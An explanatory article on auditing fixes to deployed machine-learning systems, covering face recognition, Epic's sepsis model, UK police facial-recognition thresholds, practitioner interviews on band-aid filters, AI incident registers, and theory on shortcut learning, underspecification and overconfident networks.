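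In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on other images. When the algorithms checked whether two photos showed the same person, their false-positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The results show that large gaps between groups remained common in related software, but they can't show that the 2018 repairs failed, because matching faces is a different task from labelling gender.

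The University of Colorado study that came before Google withdrew its gender labels is closer to the original task. The services it tested, including Microsoft's, did well on cisgender people but often misidentified trans men. The parliamentary test had no separate category for trans people, so a company could do very well on it without fixing that error.

IBM left the face-recognition market in June 2020 and shut down its service, so auditors can no longer test the repaired version on new faces.

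### Epic's alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a person's own organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model updates the score every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when it rises above a threshold chosen by the hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

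*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (about 7%) of those stays. With the threshold at 6, the model caught 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), so staff had about seven false alarms for every correct one.

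Changing the threshold could have reduced one of these problems only by making the other worse. Both occurred because the model ranked patients poorly. Its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, was 0.63. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

Epic, which had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from its own tests, disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals add these codes for payment, and he considered them too imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. A repeated audit therefore has to use the same definition of a correct answer and the same kind of input as the first.

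*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and reported an average AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an exception. Results varied greatly between hospitals.

### The revised model at other hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula, a weighted sum of the patient's data, with a large set of decision trees, and it let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients. The revision also addressed criticisms of the first version's design, including its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may warn them about something they already suspect.

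*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of the revision. It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version sent the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background, so neither version had easier patients.

The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. If each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version would have sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The number of false alarms per correct alert would fall from 6–13 to 3–7.

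| Health system | AUC of new version | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds in the table differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have fewer false alarms but would catch less than 60% of its cases. The new version also did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival. Such cases are probably easier to detect than sepsis that develops during a long stay for another illness.

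The last column shows a drawback that the AUC does not measure. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. However, an alarm could have given little warning for patients already so ill on arrival.

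Sending live alerts may have made the new version look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

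Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem because staff never saw the scores. Their preprint covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston in 2024. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, unlike all four systems in the larger study. The AUC was 0.86, so the revision seems to rank patients well even without local adjustment. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of cases, with six false alarms for each correct alarm.

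That calculation used a single score for each patient, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. But a nurse sees a series of scores, about 480 for a patient who stays five days, and each could raise an alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one.

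Wong and colleagues also found worse results when they counted individual predictions, but the drop was smaller. Their AUC for sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85. The two studies used different methods, and local adjustment may explain some of the difference.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the alarm for eight hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies. In their simulation, silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct stayed low. In the Boston data, it lowered the hour-by-hour AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. A likely reason is that a patient's false first alarm silenced a later one that would have been correct.

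### UK police and the raised threshold

British police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores each photo's similarity to the picture and returns those above a threshold as possible matches. On 4 December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) made public a test of this software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), the UK's national measurement institute, had run the test for the Home Office.

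The NPL measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, the rates at one of the lower thresholds were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

| Person in the picture | Wrong matches per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|
| White | 4 |
| Asian | 400 |
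| Black | 550 |

Black women had the highest rate of wrong matches, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. As in *Gender Shades*, skin colour alone therefore can't explain the gap.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs received an earlier NPL review in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

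The drawback of the change, according to the council's documents, was that the share of searches returning a possible match for an officer to look at fell from 56% to 14%.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology counts 252,798 searches of this general kind in England and Wales in 2024. If all of them had used the national database, the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 106,000 searches.

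Not all of the 420 possible matches lost per 1,000 searches were useful, because a possible match may be wrong. The NPL's test rates allow a rough estimate, assuming the police's usual threshold produced the same rates. Even if every search had been for a Black woman not in the database, wrong matches would have made up only about 100 of the 560. At least 320 of the 420 lost results would then have come from searches for people in the database, and many of those probably included the right person.

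This estimate could be badly off, because stills from security cameras may be much worse than the test pictures, and a list of possible matches can leave out the right person even when their photo is in the database. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use. Still, the estimate makes it plausible that forces lost real leads. That does not make the lower threshold fair, because the wrong matches fell mostly on particular groups.

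The Home Office says trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match. Review may be a weak safeguard against wrong matches, because the software returns people who look like the suspect. Reviewers in Florida faced a similar difficulty when they mistook a clarinet for a rifle.

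### Why a threshold worked better for live cameras

Police also use facial recognition on live video to look for people on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses software from a different company, NEC. The NPL tested this software in 2023. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that differences between groups were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, significantly more Black people than white or Asian people had false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56.

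The live system still produced useful results at a threshold of 0.6. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. This is probably partly because the live system compares each face with fewer photos. If the chance of a false match with any one photo were one in a billion, a search of 19 million photos would produce a false match about 1.9% of the time, and a search of a 10,000-person watchlist would produce one about 0.001% of the time. A system that searches the larger collection needs a stricter threshold or better software to keep false matches equally rare.

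The groups did not differ significantly at 0.6, but a test may contain too few of these rare false positives to reveal a difference.

### The replacement

The Home Office chose to replace the police database's software with an algorithm it had bought from another company, Idemia. It said that independent testing, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), had found "no statistically significant bias". In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test the algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. Meanwhile the old system stayed in use. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how forces use the technology.

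Updating the existing software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 while the police were still using 5.5. Cognitec claims the later versions are more accurate and much less biased.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, had no chance to press for these repairs earlier. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

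The NPL has since tested live-camera software from another company, Corsight. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* says the test used the same method and images as the 2023 test of NEC's software. This makes the two products easy to compare. But reusing the images would make them less valuable if developers began choosing new versions by their scores on those images.

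### Which repairs helped people outside the tests

The sepsis revision has the strongest evidence. Most of the later patients were at hospitals that had no part in the 2021 audit, and Epic could not have trained the 2022 model on people who fell ill in 2024. Running the old version on the same patients also showed that the improvement came from the revision, at least where hospitals had adjusted it. Neither evaluation was designed to test whether the revision saved lives. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still had the original.

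Both audits of the gender classifiers used the same 1,270 politicians. Some of the improvement probably carries over to other darker-skinned women, particularly with IBM's classifier, whose remaining errors suggest that the company did not just tune it to the test. But the politicians were facing the camera in well-lit official portraits, and the improvement could be quite different in size on ordinary snapshots.

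Raising a threshold can only remove matches, so no second test was needed to show that the police's higher threshold would reduce wrong matches outside the NPL's sample. It was unclear how many correct matches would also be lost. To weigh that loss against the reduction in wrong matches, the Home Office would have to follow up a sample of real searches and publish the number of correct and wrong matches at each threshold, separately for each group.

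## Interviews and incident records: how developers choose a fix

A team found that its photo-captioning software often described female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to an imbalance in the training data, but fixed it by replacing the labels "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". Like Google's "person", the new label is true of everyone it covers, but it would not have changed any link the model had learned between women and nursing.

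Team members described this to Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Audits can measure what a fix did, but outsiders usually have to ask developers why they chose it.

### Who the researchers asked

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, whose products included chatbots, web search and image captioning. The researchers asked them to recall times when their team had discovered a fairness problem, and to explain how they decided what to do about it and what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle. The researchers then surveyed 267 other practitioners to test how common the answers were.

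For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running in areas such as finance, advertising and self-driving cars. They asked about faults of every kind, and their questions included how the engineers learned of a bug, how they reacted and when they decided to retrain. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) also reports on 18 engineers, but the interviews appear to be the same ones, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

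### How developers learn of a failure

Many of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed learned of serious fairness problems from customers or the press. An engineer working on image classification said that after releasing the model, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious problems only after release. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed.

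Teams tested their systems before release, but they had to think of the right groups to test. One captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. A developer explained that adding photos was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like. The developer could have picked out photos of Beyoncé, for example, but not of a star from Taiwan.

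Failures can also go unnoticed because the software keeps running. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups, describes systems that fail by making wrong decisions instead of crashing. One engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study, who worked in finance, waited at least two weeks for the correct answers that would reveal such failures.

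Engineers therefore set automatic alerts on the data going into and out of a model, but most of these alerts are useless. If a team sets 200 independent alerts, each with a 1% chance of going off for no reason on a given day, it will get at least one false alarm on 87% of days. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said people typically ignored most of them, which makes it easy to miss a real failure.

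Two surveys seem to conflict on how much developers rely on users to report problems. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), 47% of 91 practitioners across 11 countries used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand and only 9% relied on user feedback. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025), however, 19 of 30 practitioners said they learned from user feedback that a model was failing, and 16 named monitoring tools.

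The difference may arise because Naveed and colleagues appear to have put each person under a single method, while Abdelkader and colleagues let respondents name several. If so, user complaints are a common source of information, but few teams use them alone. The smaller survey also recruited people through its researchers' contacts and online forums, and the researchers ran it partly to support a monitoring system they had designed.

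### Why rules and filters accumulate

An engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues worked on a chatbot that suggested replies to customers. If a customer asked when the business opened, the model might answer "9 am" without any information about the opening hours. The team added a filter that blocked any suggested reply containing a time. The engineer said, "We have a lot of filters." The team found other problems by testing the model and releasing it to a few users first. When a colleague noticed an odd reply, they would ask whether to add a rule for it.

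Besides the reported reply, that filter also blocks "10 am" and "noon", and it would block them even if the time were correct. According to Shankar and colleagues, adding filters worked better for this team than trying to retrain the model to say the right thing, because the team wanted to keep the product running with little interruption. Another engineer, in cybersecurity, described a similar layer of rules that removed unimportant alarms. Only these two of the 18 interviewees described such a layer, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

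Google's removal of the "gorilla" label shows that a rule can be released in about a day, though neither set of interviews includes release times for rules. An advertising engineer told Shankar and colleagues that trying out a new feature took more than three months, because the feature had to pass several stages of testing. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a company would presumably hurry an urgent repair. Retraining itself can be quick. One engineer's team did it in three to four hours. Most of the delay seems to come from getting labelled examples and checking the new model.

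Naveed and colleagues asked how long it took to find and fix a problem. Of the respondents, 44% said one to two days, 16% said less than a day, and 39% said three days or more. These figures cover slow servers and security faults as well as wrong answers, so the time needed to correct a classifier may be quite different.

Developers also choose local fixes because they fear disrupting behaviour that already works. One developer told Holstein and colleagues that changes to data or models could improve the measured results while users noticed that their own case had got worse. To reduce this risk, several teams made many "band-aid" fixes, such as blocking particular outputs, instead of addressing the cause.

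A band-aid fix is reasonable if the error is a one-off, but it can cause new harm. Some interviewees said blocking certain outputs had been unfair to other users. For example, a chatbot that refused every message containing the word "gay" would stop some insults but also refuse messages from people describing their own lives.

Teams often can't tell whether an error is a one-off. A manager of a translation product said that colleagues would be more likely to agree to fix a problem if someone could show them a hundred examples of it. A customer complaint usually contains only one example. Of the survey respondents Holstein and colleagues asked, 62% said a tool for finding more instances of an error would be very or extremely useful.

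The causes can be just as hard to find. Most of the bugs reported to Shankar and colleagues were unique to one team, such as forgetting to remove apostrophes from text, so engineers had no standard list of faults to check. One engineer recalled a large code change that reversed the correct answers in the training data. A colleague happened to notice the error while reading the code. The engineer thought nobody would have found it after release, because it would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

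Some engineers also inherited systems that nobody fully understood. At one company, nobody touched part of the software because it was already in use and its main developer had left. In such a system, a filter on the output may be the only change anyone feels safe making.

Most of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees said their organisations generally didn't reward work on fairness problems, and some did it in their own time. In the survey, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

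### How teams decide whether to retrain

Retraining is common despite these obstacles. Naveed and colleagues list it among the main remedies for falling accuracy, and Shankar and colleagues' engineers retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None of the engineers described a scientific method for choosing the interval. The team whose training took three to four hours started a new run whenever the previous one finished.

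Another team retrained its model every day so that it would never be more than a day out of date. Daily retraining should help when inputs change gradually and the new data includes correct answers. It may not help with an error caused by a gap in the training data, because each day's examples may have the same gap. For example, Jigsaw could have retrained its toxicity classifier every night on Wikipedia comments without getting many more harmless sentences containing the word "gay".

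About a fifth of Holstein and colleagues' survey respondents said their team had tried to correct a fairness problem. Of these roughly 56 people, 73% said the team had collected more training data. One captioning developer called this a last resort because of the cost, while a product manager on another captioning team said their team usually started there.

Teams rarely knew how much data they needed. That product manager described the process as "hope and trial and error", based on the developers' experience with similar models. A developer on the same team said their first estimates were often wrong, which wasted time because it took two weeks to check each one. A filter is much easier to plan, because a developer can check at once whether it blocks the reported output.

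If a new model performs badly, engineers can return to an older or simpler one. This restores service quickly, but it brings back whatever errors the older model made.

Ten of the 18 engineers added failures from live use to the test sets for later models. At one company, three people met weekly to review a queue of wrong predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples. Of the practices described in the interviews, this comes closest to testing whether a repair works on variants of the reported input. It depends on the analysts guessing the cause correctly, since the cause determines which examples count as similar.

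### What the interviews can't establish

The interviews are good evidence of what developers do and the reasons they give, but neither group of researchers measured error rates before and after the fixes. For example, the caption team said it had resolved the doctor and nurse problem, but nobody published a test of how the software described women in other jobs.

A developer's explanation of why a fix worked may also be wrong. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that people often "try everything" and afterwards come up with a nice-sounding reason for the result.

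Holstein and colleagues looked for teams whose products had already received bad press, and they think their interviewees may have been unusually motivated to address fairness. Many others declined to take part for fear of harming their company's reputation. Other teams' practices could therefore be worse than those the interviewees described.

### What incident registers record

Public registers cover many more companies, but in much less detail. The largest include the AI Incident Database, whose founders were inspired by the records that help airlines learn from crashes. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. An entry links press reports about the event and names the developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026),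 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026.

Other registers use different criteria for what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The AIAAIC Repository also includes controversies such as misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Adding the registers' totals would make little sense, because they count different things and some events appear in more than one register.

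Researchers have tried to sort incident records by cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the database's classification scheme, which connects a system's goal and method to the technical fault behind the failure. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers independently classified 874 incidents by type of failure and resolved their disagreements as they went.

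Two readers can agree on the cause of an incident and both be wrong, because they rely on the same press reports. Early reports on the Google Photos incident, for instance, lacked the former employees' account of the training data, which appeared only in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a much better documented case, in which a researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. He could do so because official investigators had published the details.

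Richards and colleagues also studied how developers responded to incidents. The database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, hoping companies would explain what had gone wrong. Of 962 incidents, 48 had at least one tagged response, and there were 163 tagged reports in total. The researchers found that only five of these reports were official statements volunteered by a developer or user of the system. The rest included reactions from victims and lawmakers, and quotes companies had given to journalists. In one quote, a spokesperson defended a hospital sepsis model by saying customers could tailor it to their own practice.

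In their official statements, the companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. A company with no recorded response may have fixed the problem without announcing it, so nobody can use the database to count how often developers chose a filter, a new threshold or retraining.

### Which failures reach a register

Journalists tend to report failures that are surprising or controversial, and only a small fraction of those reports are submitted to the AI Incident Database. Nearly all the submitted reports are in English. Most submitters have sent one report, but a few, mostly current or former editors of the database, have each sent hundreds. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more failures, more press interest or more submissions from an editor.

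A chatbot that suggests the wrong opening time is unlikely to appear in public incident records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies keep better records of such errors, but that outsiders can't read them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, but this requirement probably doesn't cover most spam filters or photo taggers.

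Incident registers also depend on the press to report whether a fix worked. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A later test, such as WIRED's search for gorillas in Google Photos three years after the original complaint, enters the record only if a journalist runs it and somebody submits the article.

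## Theory: why good test results do not show which new inputs will fail

The teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed tested their classifiers before release, yet many learned of serious failures from customers or the press. One reason is that two classifiers can follow quite different rules and still get the same test result.

Suppose a developer builds two classifiers that label photos of animals as "cow" or "camel". One relies on the animal's shape. The other relies on the background, and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Both are correct on 95% of the developer's held-out photos. The errors come from a few photos where the animal is half hidden, which the shape classifier gets wrong, and a few of cows standing on beaches, which the background classifier gets wrong.

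A customer then uses them in a region where most cows live on dry, sandy ground and many camels graze on grass. There, the background matches the label only 30% of the time.

| Photos | Accuracy of shape classifier | Accuracy of background classifier | Photos on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's held-out photos | 95% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Customer's photos | 95% | 30% | 68% |

(The last column assumes that shape and background mislead independently of each other.) Testing on a million more of the developer's photos would only measure the two 95% figures more precisely.

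### Shortcuts

A classifier that relies on an image's background is using a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a classifier might learn by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on held-out ones. A shortcut rule works on both and fails only when conditions change. The intended rule works even then. An ordinary held-out test can therefore expose overfitting but not a shortcut.

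In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have sorted these images by at least three rules, using the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but it had learned to use location, so it did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners.

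Real shortcuts are harder to guess. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

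Some shortcuts come from how people collected the photos. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of only one category. Other shortcuts reflect real patterns, such as cows standing on grass more often than camels do. More careful collection could remove the signature, but photos representative of the world's cows would still mostly show grass. This helps explain why shortcuts survive in very large datasets.

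Training may also favour the shortcut over the intended feature when the shortcut is easier to learn or the intended feature is noisier. If more of the animals had been half hidden, so that shape agreed with the label only 90% of the time, the background classifier would have scored better on the test, and the developer would probably have released it.

### Models that differ only in a random seed

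In some tasks, the shortcut contains information that the intended features lack. Doctors draw ink marks around moles that worry them, and they may be judging by things a photo doesn't show. When they are, a skin-cancer classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on held-out photos than one that uses it, so a classifier trained for the highest score will tend to use the ink.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Often the intended features are sufficient, but many other rules score about as well, so training produces one of these rules more or less arbitrarily. They call such a training process *underspecified*. Two classifiers trained in the same way can therefore have different faults, whereas they would have the same fault if the ink were the only problem.

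To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photos, distorted versions of those photos, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained on about 300 million images before ImageNet. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

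| Test photos | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photos, but their accuracies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the accuracies on pixelated photos follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about ten percentage points apart. Choosing the copy that scored best on ordinary photos would not have helped much, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between that score and accuracy on the distorted photos.

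The ObjectNet result is different. The copies had almost the same accuracy, so a developer who had tested one could have predicted the accuracy of the next. But two ResNet copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photos on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. (In some of these cases both answers were wrong.)

The seed can affect medical classifiers too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, then tested them on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies varied more in accuracy on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies were about equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. A hospital with that camera could therefore have received a better or worse classifier depending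 only on the seed.

Unwanted associations also varied. In another experiment, 100 language classifiers judged how similar two sentences were, such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking". They all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but the correlation between their judgements and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The captioning team that replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional" might have found a stronger or weaker link between women and nursing if it had retrained its model with another seed.

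This complicates any test of a repair. Suppose a developer adds photos of umbrellas to a gun detector's training data and retrains it, and the false alarm disappears. Either the new photos or the new seed may have corrected the error. To find out, the developer could train several copies with the added photos and several without, much as Dixon and colleagues trained each version of their toxicity classifier ten times.

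### A limit on the error in a new setting

Learning theory does offer a guarantee about new settings, but it includes a quantity that the developer usually can't measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the following for classifiers with two categories:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + *λ*

An ordinary held-out test estimates the error in the old setting. The divergence, *d*, measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two rules the classifier could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and half of *d* is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of old-setting and new-setting error rates that any one of these rules can achieve.

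The proof compares the classifier with that best single rule. In the new setting, the classifier can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best rule or where the best rule is wrong. The two can disagree at most ½*d* more often in the new setting than in the old one, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

In the cow and camel example, suppose the shape and background classifiers are the only possible rules. Both have an old error of 5%. Their disagreement rises from 9.5% in the old setting to 68% in the new one, so ½*d* is 58.5%. The best single rule is shape, which is wrong 5% of the time in each setting, so *λ* is 10%. The bound on the new error is therefore 5 + 58.5 + 10 = 73.5%. This is close to the background classifier's actual new error of 70%. But the bound is also 73.5% for the shape classifier, whose new error is only 5%, because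 both classifiers have the same old error.

A neural network can learn so many rules that some pair of them may agree on nearly all the old photos and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The bound then permits any error rate. Ben-David and colleagues had this problem even with much simpler classifiers, which judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. Classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product did worse on reviews of clothing, as the theory suggests. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing between two categories, so the bound did not guarantee better results than guessing.

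The developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled photos, since counting disagreements doesn't require the right answers. (The full bound has another term, which allows for the limited number of photos and shrinks as that number grows.) But *λ* depends on how often a rule is wrong in the new setting, which the developer can't count without labels. The customer's photos would look the same if the labels there followed the background 95% of the time and the shape 30%, or if both features were right only half the time. In the second case, *λ* would be 55% instead of 10%.

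Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough new labels to estimate *λ* accurately could train a new classifier on them and would not need to adapt the old one. For the reviews, they assumed that *λ* was small because words of praise probably mean much the same for a book as for a frying pan. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of the task rather than from the unlabelled text.

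A developer can still detect from unlabelled photos that a classifier is failing. With two categories, one of the classifiers must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 68% of the customer's photos, their error rates must add up to at least 68%, so at least one of them is wrong on 34% or more. Labelling ten of those disagreements would almost certainly show which one, because the shape classifier is right in about 98% of them. This works only if the two classifiers rely on different features, because two background classifiers would fail on the same photos without disagreeing.

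### Why a high score is no warning

The background classifier's scores don't reveal the problem either. If it is calibrated on the developer's photos, it gives every answer a score of 0.95. It gives its answers on the customer's photos the same score, although only 30% of those answers are right.

A photo of a llama causes a different problem because neither of the classifier's labels, "cow" and "camel", is correct. The classifier still has to divide its score between them, like the cat-and-dog classifier given a toaster, so a high score for "camel" means only that it rates "camel" well above "cow".

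Some networks even become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. A network first computes a raw output for each category. It then raises *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by their total, so the scores add up to one. Raw outputs of 2 and 1 give a top score of 0.73. Outputs of 20 and 10 have the same ratio but give a top score of 0.99995, because the scores depend only on the difference between the outputs.

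Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any it was trained on. Its basic units, called ReLUs, leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the result eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gaps between the raw outputs keep growing, and the top score approaches one.

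The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, as it is with ReLUs or a close variant, the usual kinds of layer, and average or maximum pooling.
- No two categories may have identical weights within any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network.
- The result holds for almost every direction in which an input can grow, but there may be exceptions.
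- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

The last condition excludes ordinary images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, though networks can also give high scores to meaningless images. A photo of a llama is unfamiliar to the classifier, but its pixel values are in the same range as those in a photo of a camel. The theorem is more relevant to a sensor whose readings can go far beyond the range of the training data.

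Where it does apply, the usual correction for poor calibration, dividing all the raw outputs by the same number, slows the rise in confidence, but the top score still approaches one. Not every design has this problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, give nearly equal scores to all categories when the input is far from every example.

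Many newer networks include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step keeps a network's expected output within a limit, however extreme the input. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that have finished training. In small experiments with ordinary networks, outputs continued the last trend in the data indefinitely without the step, but soon levelled off with it.

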